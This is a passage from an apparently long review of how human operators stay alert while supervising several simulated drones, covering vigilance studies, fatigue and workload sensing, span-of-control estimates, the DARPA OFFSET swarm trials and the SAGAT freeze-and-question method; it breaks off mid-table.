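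The mission required people to be busy only 1.9 per cent of the time, but they were busy 11.4 per cent of the time on average, with little difference between the three groups. They filled the extra time by ordering more searches and revising plans unnecessarily. Those who did more of this found and destroyed targets faster, but they answered headquarters' questions about the mission less accurately, and their vehicles tracked targets less well because the interruptions interfered with the software. These are correlations, so the extra work may not have caused either the gains or the losses.

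Results varied widely. Five participants destroyed neither of the two hostile targets, while more than a third of the group destroyed both. The winner paid full attention for 75 per cent of the mission. The runner-up scored almost as well, although he spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant. During the argument, he looked back at his mission about 42 times an hour. Three of the eight best performers paid less attention than average.

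*Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013) concludes that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. It reports that four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and that people generally responded faster to the system's prompts as the hours passed, even though their attention was declining.

That conclusion is too optimistic for weapons supervision. It depends on a few people whom the researchers picked out afterwards because they had scored well. The mission also suited occasional glances, since a button blinked when the software had a new plan and a window opened when it needed approval for a launch. An operator who looks up every minute and a half can answer these prompts, but may not notice a drone drifting out of its search area when no prompt appears. Hart defined vigilance as attention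 to the screen and did not measure false alarms, so the thesis shows that people looked less, not that they became worse at detecting faults.

### Chimes, and an alarm after hours of quiet

The runner-up's regular glances may have kept him aware of the mission, which gave the MIT laboratory the idea of using a sound to make other people glance regularly too. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine MIT students run two four-hour missions on different days. During one mission, their headphones played doorbell-like chimes at a rate that rose and fell on a preset cycle.

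The chimes made no significant difference to performance, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some students found the chimes confusing because the cue to pay attention came when they were already working. There was also little distraction for the chimes to reduce, because this group was far more attentive than Hart's, giving the mission full attention for 64 per cent of the time and ignoring it for only 12 per cent.

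The researchers saw a possible benefit for the most distracted student, the only one whose attention rose and fell with the chimes. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first. This mixed result from one person is a weak basis for adding chimes to control stations.

Researchers from the same laboratory also tested what happens when a quiet watch suddenly becomes busy. In *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, Thornburg, Peterse and Liu put 36 people in a simulated nuclear control room for four hours and gave each of them one alarm, after 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 hours. To clear it, participants had to identify the fault and work through a written procedure. Half of them could use phones, books and the internet during the session, while the other half had none of these.

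Fourteen of the 18 people without distractions cleared the alarm, compared with 8 of the 18 with distractions. The timing of the alarm seemed to matter even more. The success rate was 92 per cent for the earliest alarm, 58 per cent for the middle one and 33 per cent for the latest. The last figure is an unfair measure because those participants had only half an hour before the experiment ended, and successful people took 51 minutes on average. People with the middle alarm had an hour and a half, so lack of time explains less of their difficulty. But only 12 people had each alarm time, and participants had trained for only about 15 minutes on procedures that the researchers considered confusing.

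Without their phones, many people looked around the laboratory instead of watching the reactor. How much attention they had paid before the alarm did not predict how well they handled it. Hart's runner-up had to make short decisions when prompted by the software, whereas the reactor operators had to diagnose a fault without preparation. An operator whose drone leaves its area has to notice the problem without a prompt and then diagnose it, which combines the difficult parts of both jobs.

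### Two hours of checking the software's advice

In a larger and busier experiment, a team from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory had 131 psychology students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with about two small tasks a minute. The two most important tasks came up 60 times each. In one, students had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among other symbols on a picture. In the other, they had 20 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike on the tanks that the software had marked as enemy. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in their proportions and gun length.

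The software recommended an answer each time, and the student accepted or changed it. The software was right 87 per cent of the time for about half the students and 60 per cent of the time for the rest.

On the strike task, students with the less reliable software performed fairly steadily for 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Their largest drop in performance had an effect size of 1.99; researchers usually consider 0.8 large. The largest drop with the more reliable software was about half as big. Students' performance declined less on the counting task, and on both tasks they left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes.

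On the strike task, students relied on the software less as time went on, even when it was usually right, although the researchers had expected fatigue to make them rely on it more. At first they agreed with it more often than its accuracy justified, and by the end less often. The researchers suggest that checking the advice had become an extra task, so students saved effort by ignoring it. If so, a commander cannot assume that fatigue will change operators' reliance on software in a predictable direction. An operator might approve the software's targets too readily early in a shift and overrule good advice later.

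Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine pictures of each kind, so some of the variation between periods may be noise. The team also scored overall accuracy without separating hits from false alarms, so the results don't show whether tired students authorised more bad strikes or blocked more good ones, which is the most important question for a weapon.

### Why people get worse

One family of theories holds that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. On this view, harder tasks and lost sleep should make the decline in performance steeper, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments showing both. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites others in which performance declined more when a task used both spatial and verbal memory than when it used only one. The Florida results also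 fit, since students' performance slipped more on the difficult tanks than on the easy diamonds.

The students' recovery in the last 15 minutes is harder to explain by exhaustion, because none of them had rested. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and they apparently made an extra effort. They had also rated the workload at about 36 out of 100, which is low for an exhausting task.

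In underload theories, by contrast, the mind wanders because the job is too dull to hold attention. These theories predict more off-task thinking as time passes and better performance when the work becomes more interesting, and experiments support both predictions. Hart's participants, who ignored the mission for almost half the time and invented work that it did not require, seem to fit these theories well. But boredom alone does not explain why harder discriminations often worsen the decline in performance.

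Some researchers therefore think people perform best when they have neither too little work nor too much. In one recent experiment, performance declined under low and high mental loads but not under a moderate one, though later work has not always reproduced this. Other researchers abandon the idea that attention is a supply that runs out. On the "opportunity cost" view, people keep weighing the value of watching against the value of doing something else, without necessarily being aware of it. If so, performance should respond quickly to incentives and to the end of a shift.

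Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the vigilance decrement as a central unsolved problem after more than 75 years of research. The drone experiments best fit the idea that people ration their effort and that difficult judgements suffer first when they do. This would explain the wandering attention at MIT and the late recovery in Florida, but neither experiment was designed to test it against the alternatives.

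### Is the decline a product of the laboratory?

The psychologist Peter Hancock attributes the vigilance decrement to the task. He calls the decrement "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm that treatment causes, because experimenters impose a pointless watch on people who have no control over it, which predictably makes their performance decline. On this view, performance should decline little or not at all in a well-designed job that gives people some control and a reason to care.

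Some evidence supports this. People do better on watch tasks when they can set the pace themselves. In an earlier drone simulation, the decline disappeared when participants could use a mouse to destroy the threats they spotted. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study of mammography, where missing a tumour has more serious consequences than missing a double jump, and readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall over time.

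They reply that people also lose vigilance in realistic settings, including automated driving and military surveillance. In 2009, a Northwest Airlines crew flew 150 miles past Minneapolis, which Mkrtchyan and colleagues attribute partly to low vigilance in an automated cockpit. Hancock's remedy is also hard to apply to weapons. Someone supervising six drones cannot choose when one of them will malfunction, and it would be dangerous to give bored operators more chances to fire just to keep them interested.

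Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how quickly people's performance declines more than how likely it is to decline at all. Mackworth's watchers declined most steeply in the first half hour, while the Florida students with the less reliable software showed no sustained drop on the strike task until about 45 minutes in. In other respects the experiments may understate the problem. Real drone missions can last 8 to 12 hours, according to Hart, and none of these participants had been doing the job for months. Sibley and colleagues complain that most studies of drone supervision give people six or seven tasks a minute, which keeps them much busier than many real missions would.

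### Which remedies work

Very few studies compare remedies directly, and the measured effects come from quite different tasks.

| Remedy | Task | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A half-hour break or a telephone call | Mackworth's clock | Reduced or removed the decline in detections |
| A 30-second interruption every five minutes | A clock task combined with light flashes | Markedly reduced both the decline in detections and the slowing of responses |
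| Removing phones, books and the internet | Simulated reactor, four hours | 14 of 18 people cleared an alarm, against 8 of 18 with distractions |
| Preset chimes | Four simulated vehicles, four hours | No significant change in performance |
| More frequent targets | Spotting a larger disk in a row of six | More hits, but also more false alarms |

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining vigilance, and even very short ones help. But the evidence comes from simple displays, and the drone experiments did not test breaks or rotation. Thornburg and colleagues suggested shorter shifts after seeing how badly people handled late alarms, but did not test them. A break also leaves the drones unwatched unless someone else takes over, and that person has to learn what each drone is doing. A second operator who already shares the display could cover a short break more safely than one coming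 from another room.

Adding work carries a risk, because Hart's busiest participants were better at finding targets but worse at answering questions about their own mission. Extra work should therefore make the operator look at the drones, for example by having them compare each drone's camera picture with its position on the map rather than fill in an unrelated form.

Operators can also learn to answer alerts by habit. Many trains have a pedal or button that the driver must press regularly to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) describes research showing that drivers learn to respond automatically, even when their vigilance and awareness have declined. A commander who saw prompt responses from the truck would learn little more than that the operator was awake. An alert that required a specific answer, such as which drone was nearest the road,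 would be harder to answer by habit.

Showing the operator a simulated fault from time to time would go further. None of the drone experiments tried this, but there is reason to think it would help, particularly with reluctance. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, targets made up between 2 and 36 per cent of the displays. When targets were common, people reported more real targets but also raised more false alarms, which means they had lowered their criterion for reporting a target. Test faults could likewise make drone operators readier to report real faults, but also lead to more needless aborts.

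Test faults would also let the commander give the operator feedback on their performance. Feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, and Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that its benefit depends partly on the watcher's cognitive ability. On a live weapons display, however, an operator who has seen ten simulated faults that night may mistake a real fault for another test. The station would therefore need to reveal each test as soon as the operator had responded, and the operator would have to treat every fault as real until then.

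Choosing operators who tolerate boredom would avoid some of these problems, but no one knows how to identify such operators. In Hart's experiment, regular video-game players were worse at destroying hostile targets, but only about a third of the participants played regularly. Mkrtchyan and colleagues found that their best and worst performers scored the same on a test of boredom proneness. In the much larger Florida experiment, none of five standard personality traits predicted performance.

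## Sensing an operator's alertness and workload

Researchers have tried measuring operators directly because nobody can yet predict who will cope with a long, quiet watch. Rings, chest straps, cameras and scalp electrodes record sleep, heartbeat, eye movements and brain activity, and software uses the recordings to estimate how alert or busy someone is. The estimate might show the commander of the six drones that the operator slept badly or couldn't handle a seventh drone.

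Alertness is how ready a person is to notice and respond. Workload is how much the job demands compared with what the person can manage. An operator can be wide awake with nothing to do, or exhausted and very busy, so a measure of one is a poor estimate of the other.

### A reaction test for sleepiness

The standard test of alertness is the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), which David Dinges and John Powell introduced in 1985. A person watches a small display and presses a button as soon as a counter starts running. The test lasts 10 minutes, and the counter starts at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. A rested adult usually responds in about a quarter of a second. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse, and people lapse much more often when they are short of sleep. Practice improves their results very little, so researchers can repeat the test every day.

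A ten-minute test is a long interruption at work, so there is also a three-minute version with intervals of 1 to 4 seconds. People lapse less often in this test, so its developers lowered the threshold for a lapse to 355 milliseconds. The shorter version still distinguishes rested people from sleepy ones, but less sharply.

The test is useful because tired people misjudge their own alertness. In an experiment that Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published in 2003, adults were limited to six hours in bed or less each night for two weeks. By the end, they performed as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepy. A tired operator may therefore sincerely report being fine while performing poorly.

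In 2006, William Thompson and colleagues studied US Air Force Predator crews on rotating shifts and reported declines in alertness, mood and performance. Lost sleep could explain this, but so could hours of watching a screen on which nothing happened. The psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) is much better at detecting lost sleep than the effects of monotony. Someone whose attention drifts from a map display in the third hour, as happened with Hart's participants, can usually concentrate for the test's three minutes of button-pressing. An operator also cannot take the test on watch without looking away from the drones, so it makes more sense as a check before the shift than as a monitor during it.

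Fatigue models predict an operator's test performance without testing them. The SAFTE model, which Steven Hursh and colleagues developed for the US military, treats rest as a reservoir that fills during sleep and drains during waking hours. The model adds a daily rhythm, with its low point in the early morning, and a short spell of grogginess after waking. It predicts performance hour by hour as a percentage of a rested person's. A planner could enter next week's watch schedule and see that the truck's operator will probably be at their worst shortly before dawn. But the prediction is for an average person, and people differ a great deal in how well they tolerate lost sleep. Its accuracy also depends on the record of how much the operator slept, and a schedule shows only when they could have slept.

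### Sleep rings on warships

The US Navy is trying to obtain that record with wearable devices. In 2017 the destroyers Fitzgerald and John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in the Pacific, killing 17 sailors. Investigators named fatigue as a factor in both collisions. The Navy soon introduced watch schedules closer to the body's natural rhythm, but Military Times' *Starlink Oura rings to help monitor sailor fatigue underway* (2025) describes slower progress on measuring fatigue. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended in 2021 that the Navy collect fatigue data systematically. Two years later it found that the Navy had not fully carried out its plan.

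That plan is the CREW programme, short for Command Readiness, Endurance and Watchstanding. In an early trial, about 250 sailors and 50 Marines on the amphibious ship Essex wore a ring and a bracelet that tracked their sleep, heart rate and breathing, according to *Why 300 Sailors and Marines Deployed on an Amphibious Ship* (2021). A larger trial followed in 2024 and 2025, when 1,362 sailors on nine destroyers received Oura rings for deployments of 5 to 11 months. Markwald, Roma and colleagues report in *Wearable Data Utility and Perceived Value* that 27 per cent of the sailors supplied data for more than three quarters of the available nights, and 34 per cent for less than a quarter.

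Sailors most often gave safety as their reason for not wearing the ring, and the researchers now plan to offer devices for the wrist or arm. Batteries also failed, and sailors had to open an app while connected to the ship's Starlink internet service before the researchers could receive any data. Missing data can mislead a captain, because if the most tired sailors are also the least likely to wear the ring, the ship's average will make the crew seem less tired than it is.

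Captains received a summary every two weeks and used it to adjust schedules. Some introduced quiet hours or extra rest periods, and some checked whether a new watch schedule had improved sleep. One cleared the ship's calendar of routine meetings for two days before and after each transit through a high-threat area. A report every two weeks can support sensible scheduling decisions like these, but it cannot show whether tonight's helmsman is fit to steer. Captains asked to get the data in time to change the next day's plan.

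CREW is not yet in routine use in the Navy. As of May 2025, it had no permanent funding, and the Navy had not decided whether it could require sailors to wear the devices. A year later, Lamkin (2026), in *NHRC Showcases CREW Fatigue Risk Monitoring System at Pentagon Lab Day*, described a version built with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that collects data automatically and works without the internet. The next version is due to include smartwatches. The study's execution lead still said the project was "looking to develop and implement" the system. Once in use, it will provide a "near real time" record of sleep, which can identify a sailor who is too tired to stand watch but cannot detect when a well-rested sailor stops paying attention an hour into it.

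### What the body reveals during a watch

Monitoring an operator on watch requires signals that change over seconds or minutes. Each of the usual signals also responds to several things besides alertness and workload.

| Signal | What it reflects | How fast it responds | What else changes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded from the scalp | Brain rhythms, which shift with drowsiness and mental effort | Milliseconds, though software usually averages over several seconds or more | Blinks, jaw and neck muscles, sweat, loose electrodes |
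| Pupil size | Mental effort and arousal, which widen the pupil | About a second | Light, which has a much larger effect; emotion; some drugs |
| Blinks | Drowsiness, which makes the eyelids close for longer | A minute or more for a reliable trend | Dry air, contact lenses, close visual work |
| Gaze | Where the eyes are pointing | Almost at once | Screen layout and habit |
| Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats | Effort and arousal, which usually reduce it | Half a minute to several minutes | Breathing, posture, movement, stress, fitness, caffeine |
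| Control inputs | How often and how quickly the operator acts | As soon as the operator does something | The phase of the mission, personal style, unnecessary busywork |

Some of these signals are ambiguous. Theta waves, which are slow brain waves of roughly four to eight cycles a second, become stronger both when people concentrate hard and when they are falling asleep. Software can distinguish the two states by using the location of the strongest waves on the scalp and the activity in other brain rhythms, but software relying on a single electrode could confuse an overloaded operator with a drowsy one.

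Gaze is the measure closest to what a supervisor needs to know. If the operator has not looked at drone four's icon for six minutes, the supervisor can see the problem without interpreting physiological signals. But people can look straight at something without taking it in, so gaze is better evidence of what an operator missed than of what they understood. A lack of control inputs can wrongly suggest inattention, since an attentive operator may have no reason to touch anything on a quiet night.

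Researchers can interpret the same physiological change as either stress or workload. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a group of robots while sensors recorded their heart rate and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweating. Both measures rose when the robots could not find what they needed and the volunteers had to think of alternatives. The researchers interpreted the increase as stress, whereas other systems use heart rate to calculate workload. The interpretation affects the response, because taking two drones away from an operator who is nervous about a visiting general will not remove the cause of the stress.

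### Help that switches on automatically

Combining several signals should make it easier to tell these states apart. In 2003 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory recorded seven people's brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat and breathing while they did several simulated cockpit tasks at once. An artificial neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, classified each person as resting, doing an easy version of the tasks or doing a hard one. It was right 85, 82 and 86 per cent of the time respectively. Guessing among three equally common states would have been right a third of the time.

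In 2007 Wilson and Russell used the same approach to trigger help, which engineers call adaptive aiding. Participants controlled simulated attack drones and had to examine radar images and mark targets before each drone reached its release point. When the network detected high workload, the simulation slowed the drones down to give the participant more time. Participants performed significantly better with this help than without it.

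Slowing the drones makes the task easier at any time, so this comparison alone would not show that the body signals were useful. Wilson and Russell therefore also tried slowing the drones at random moments. Slowing them when the signals called for it improved performance significantly more. They also compared setting the difficult level of the task by each person's own ability with setting it by the group average. Individual levels improved performance more, which makes sense because a pace that overwhelms one operator may leave another with time to spare.

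This remains good evidence that the idea can work, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters controlled the difficulty, so the network could learn from clearly labelled examples of easy and hard work, which a real mission doesn't provide. Shortly before the 2007 experiment, Cummings and colleagues thought that physiological triggers were not ready for operational use because the readings were noisy and varied too much between people.

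They also vary within one person from day to day. In 2012 James Christensen, Wilson, Russell and others recorded well-trained people doing several tasks at once on five days spread over a month. Three types of classifier all did much better than chance, but they made significantly more errors when trained on one day's recordings and tested on another's. Adjusting the method recovered much of the lost accuracy. For the truck, this probably means recalibrating the system at the start of a shift, when the operator and commander have other things to prepare.

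Later designers have tried to limit the harm from wrong readings. Afergan (2014) built a drone simulator that used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the operator's brain, then added drones when the operator seemed bored and removed them when the operator seemed overloaded. It made a change only when the software's confidence in its reading was high, and altered only parts of the display that the operator had no reason to be watching. Operators made 35 per cent fewer errors than with a version that did not adapt. Few weapons crews could use the method as it stands, because a commander cannot add a drone whenever an operator is bored.

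Researchers have since paid more attention to wearables, which people can tolerate for longer than an electrode cap, and to predicting workload before it becomes a problem. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), 64 people wore sensors through 52.5 minutes of simulated supervision, divided into seven periods, each with too little work, a normal amount or too much. The periods with too little work are useful because earlier systems often looked only for overload. But the workload values used to train the software came from a computer model of the tasks. If the model rates a period as hard, the software learns to treat everyone's signals during that period as signs of hard work, even those of a participant who found it easy.

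### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Wilson and Russell's help worked by giving the operator more time. A simple formula shows why time matters so much to the number of vehicles that one person can supervise, known as the span of control or "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the basic version for robots in 2003, and Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time:

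vehicles per operator = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can safely be left alone, interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it, and WT is how long it waits for the operator's attention. Suppose each drone can fly alone for 300 seconds, then waits 30 seconds for the operator, who needs another 30 seconds to deal with it. Each drone therefore takes up 60 seconds, so while one flies alone there is time for five others, making six in total.

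A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another drone, needs to remember what this one was doing, or has not noticed that it needs help. The number of drones one operator can control therefore depends on the operator's vigilance as well as on the software.

| Situation | NT | IT | WT | Vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No waiting at all | 300 s | 30 s | 0 s | 11 |
| The ordinary watch | 300 s | 30 s | 30 s | 6 |
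| A tired operator takes a minute longer to notice | 300 s | 30 s | 90 s | 3 |
| Jamming means every drone needs help sooner | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s | 2 |

The third answer is 3.5, rounded down to three. The drones in that row are unchanged, but an operator who could safely supervise six at the start of the night can now supervise only three. The last row shows the risk of setting crew sizes on a calm day, since jamming is likely to affect all six drones together and leave the truck with four more than its operator can handle.

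Even the ordinary answer of six drones is optimistic, because the formula uses averages and leaves no slack. Six drones would keep the operator fully occupied even if their requests arrived in perfect rotation, and real problems tend to arrive in clusters. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) also caution that the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that a universal number is impractical. The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of halving the neglect time than for certifying that six drones are safe.

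Changing the number of drones mid-mission can have effects that the formula leaves out. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flying in a flock. One drone disappeared during each clip, and people had to report its colour and rate their workload. When a flock shrank by two drones, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when they had watched the smaller number throughout. Larger reductions did not have this effect. The effect on accuracy was small, and watching short clips online is very different from supervising weapons. Still, the study suggests that removing one or two drones from a struggling operator may reduce their workload less than a commander expects.

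An operator can exceed the limit by giving one order to a whole group. If 30 seconds of attention is enough for 20 robots instead of one, the same formula gives a far higher total, provided the robots do not then need individual help.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested group commands on a large scale in its OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which aimed to let one person direct up to 250 ground and aerial robots across several city blocks. At the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her team measured the workload of the people in charge. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

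The "swarm commander" in these tests did the job of an operator. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, stood over a three-dimensional model of the site and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software chose suitable vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route. Drones with low batteries flew home while replacements took over. The robots looked for coded tags that stood for enemies, explosives and civilians. These tags were much easier to recognize than the real things would be in a war.

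A chest strap measured the commander's heart rate, heart-rate variability, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table recorded noise. Every five seconds, neural networks used recent readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The team added a value for visual workload and converted the total to a scale of roughly 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

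Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1 per cent) indicated overload and none indicated underload. The paper gives the overload figure as 3.2 per cent, apparently from dividing by the normal estimates alone. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams told Robertson that workload spiked for a few minutes at a time in stressful situations but did not stay high.

The timing of the spikes is more informative than the average. On 16 November, one commander tried to keep as many of 91 real vehicles moving as possible while important visitors watched. During the first 35 minutes, before the visitors left, 16 per cent of the estimates indicated overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. The longest overload of the exercise, at 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the communications network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with only 30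 simulated vehicles. Later in that shift, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks, and the estimates stayed mostly normal. Faults strained the commander more than the number of vehicles did, as the formula would predict, because a fault turns a vehicle that can operate on its own into one that needs attention.

The commanders' own accounts are consistent with this. One described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic allocation and had to choose each vehicle by hand. The launch area held both real and simulated vehicles, and starting the wrong one could have injured the safety crew.

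The "Yes!" needs several qualifications. The 100 robots included simulated ones, and the 103 different vehicles the commander deployed after the visitors left on 16 November may not all have been active at once. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to build the system. Other team members changed batteries, watched for hazards and told the commander which buildings to search. Shifts lasted at most three and a half hours. The exercise shows that two experts with considerable help could direct a very large group of robots for an afternoon, but not that they would have noticed one robot quietly doing the wrong thing.

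The measurements also had weaknesses. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the team used a fixed value from a model for visual workload, even though the job is largely visual. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. The neural networks had been trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Adams and colleagues acknowledge these limits. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a later study with the drone-delivery company Wing, counted how often people looked at each display.

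Stress also distorted the results. Just before the visitors' demonstration, the commander rated physical work at 18 out of 100 and stress at 83.5. The software estimated physical work at 61, a level that would fit someone hauling equipment. Adams and colleagues attribute such readings to the effect of stress on heart rate and breathing. The software's estimate of mental work seemed less affected, which is a reason to keep the components separate rather than rely on a single number.

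The absence of underload is even less reassuring for anyone supervising a quiet watch. On the last day, a commander was doing nothing while waiting for a colleague, but the workload estimate was still 36, well above the underload threshold of 25. Because every total included a fixed visual value, the system may have been unable to detect idleness. It could not have reliably monitored Hart's distracted participants.

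A sensor on the operator also cannot detect false information on the screen. During one network failure, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. The commander knew this, described it as "flying blind" and found it highly stressful. If the display had shown convincing but wrong positions, the commander would probably have stayed calm, and a workload monitor would have shown no problem.

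### False alarms and what to do about an alarm

A monitor that checks the operator constantly has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it checks once a minute during an eight-hour watch, or 480 times, and the operator is overloaded at 15 of those checks, about the same proportion as in OFFSET. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly raises the alarm in 5 per cent of the rest, it will produce about 13 correct alarms and 23 false ones. The operator in the truck will soon dismiss its alarms out of habit, as the staff of the treatment machine did when they pressed "continue" all day.

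Waiting for several bad readings in a row before raising an alert would remove many false alarms. But the longest overloads in OFFSET lasted about four minutes, so with a two-minute wait, even those would be half over before the alert came. Fatigue builds over hours, so a short delay matters little. This makes fatigue a more promising target than sudden overload, although more engineering work has gone into detecting overload.

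The right response to a detected problem depends on its cause. A warning may rouse a drowsy operator, but it gives an overloaded one another message to deal with. Replacing the operator helps with tiredness and boredom, but a handover during a crisis could easily make matters worse.

Slowing the system worked in Wilson and Russell's study, and a drone that can circle safely might likewise wait until its operator catches up, but a Patriot crew cannot slow down an incoming missile. In the other common form of adaptive aiding, the computer takes over more of the work when the person is struggling. This works well enough for navigation or battery changes, but with a weapon it would give the machine authority over targets just when the operator is least able to check its choices. A safer rule would let the software take over flying but withhold permission to attack until the operator has recovered.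 If the drones are defending someone, that delay could leave them unprotected, and the commander should decide in advance whether to accept the risk.

To counter boredom, Cummings and colleagues mention the reverse approach, in which the automation switches off for a period every hour so that the operator has to take manual control. This might keep an operator engaged when there is only one vehicle. With six drones, the operator would have to control them one at a time, leaving the other five less supervised than before.

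### Who sees the readings

The commander seems the natural person to receive an operator's readings, since the commander is responsible for having a fit operator at the controls. Captains in the Navy's ring trial received group averages but wanted more detail. One asked for data by name, so that a ship's best helmsman could be replaced before a difficult manoeuvre if they had slept badly for several nights. The reasoning seems sound, given that fatigue contributed to the Fitzgerald and McCain collisions.

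Sailors may reasonably worry about how else a captain will use a list of who sleeps badly. The same readings could influence a promotion or suggest an illness that a sailor has not disclosed. Markwald and colleagues list assurances against punitive use among the changes the Navy needs to make. In the trial, a worried sailor could leave the ring off. Making the ring compulsory would produce more data but would not remove the worry, and people who fear the consequences can still be less than honest about how they feel.

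Group averages offer some privacy on a destroyer with a crew of hundreds, but none in a truck with one operator. A compromise would be to give the operator the full readings, send the commander only a recommendation, such as "relieve within the hour", and keep that recommendation out of personnel files. The operator would then have less reason to hide a bad night's sleep. However, the commander would have to act without seeing the evidence and would need a replacement operator ready, which may be hard to arrange on a thinly staffed night shift.

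## Testing what operators and commanders know: the freeze-and-question method

A chest strap may show that an operator is awake and coping, but not whether they know where a particular drone is. Researchers can test this by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking. Mica Endsley, who divided situational awareness into perceiving, understanding and projecting, developed this method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in the late 1980s to compare fighter cockpit designs.

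### How a freeze works

Researchers start by interviewing experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision depends on. For example, an operator who wants to keep drones inside their search areas sometimes has to decide whether to recall one, and needs to know its position, the boundary, the wind and any detours the mission file allows. The researchers base their questions on this information because they might otherwise ask about details a good operator rightly ignores, such as a drone's exact altitude.

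The operator then runs a realistic mission in a simulator. At a random moment the simulation stops and every display goes blank. The operator answers questions for a minute or two, without talking to anyone, and then the mission resumes where it stopped. Endsley advises against freezing the simulation in the first three to five minutes, while the operator is still working out what is happening, or twice within a minute.

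The simulator records the true state of the mission at each freeze. Researchers mark each answer right or wrong against that record, allowing a margin of error that depends on how precisely the operator needs to know the fact. In one of Endsley's early air-combat tests, pilots who could report an enemy aircraft during a freeze were three times as likely to shoot it down later.

### Six questions for six drones

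Suppose the freeze comes at 2:47 a.m. in a simulation of the night watch. The operator gets a map of an area 10 kilometres on each side. It shows the roads and the search areas, each 2 kilometres square, but no drones.

| Level | Question | Correct if | Chance of guessing right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceiving | Where is drone four? | Within 500 metres | 20% |
| Perceiving | How many minutes can drone two keep flying? | Within 5 minutes | 17% |
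| Understanding | Which drone, if any, has departed from its mission? | Exact | 14% |
| Understanding | If drone five finds a permitted target now, will it attack or wait for approval? | Exact | 50% |
| Projecting | Which drone will reach the edge of its area first? | Exact | 17% |
| Projecting | Will drone six reach the road within 2 minutes, in 2 to 5, in 5 to 10, or later than that? | Exact | 25% |

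To score the last two, researchers run a copy of the simulation forward with nobody intervening.

A random mark on the map would land close enough to drone four less than 1 per cent of the time. But an operator who has lost track of the drone can still mark the middle of its search area, which is close enough about 20 per cent of the time if the drone is equally likely to be anywhere in that area. The flying time could be anything up to an hour, so a guess of 30 minutes succeeds one time in six.

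The last column adds up to 1.42, so an operator who knows only the plan will average 1.42 correct answers out of six, or 24 per cent. To correct for guessing, researchers can subtract this average from both the operator's score and the maximum. An operator with four correct answers then gets (4 − 1.42) / (6 − 1.42), or 56 per cent instead of 67.

Guessing is even easier if one answer is usually correct. If every drone is on its mission in nine out of ten freezes, an operator who always answers "none" to the third question will score 90 per cent on it. The test therefore needs plenty of freezes in which a drone is off its mission.

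Six answers are far too few to judge an operator. Endsley recommends 30 to 60 answers to each question for every display or training method under comparison. Ten operators with four freezes each would provide 40. If half of those were right, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, and somewhat wider in practice because one person's answers tend to be similar. The method is therefore better suited to choosing between two displays than to certifying one operator for a particular watch.

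### Scoring against the screen and the world

In most simulators, the display and the answer key use the same data, so an operator who remembers the screen perfectly gets full marks. Researchers cannot tell from this test what would happen if the screen were wrong. To find out, they have to introduce errors into the display and score every answer twice, once against the display and once against the true state of the simulation.

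Suppose false navigation signals have drawn drone four 2 kilometres east of its icon. The operator's mark on the map can then have four meanings:

| | Matches the true position | Does not match the true position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Matches the icon** | Impossible here, because the two are 2 km apart | The operator was attentive but misled |
| **Does not match the icon** | The operator saw through the false position | The operator lost track of the drone |

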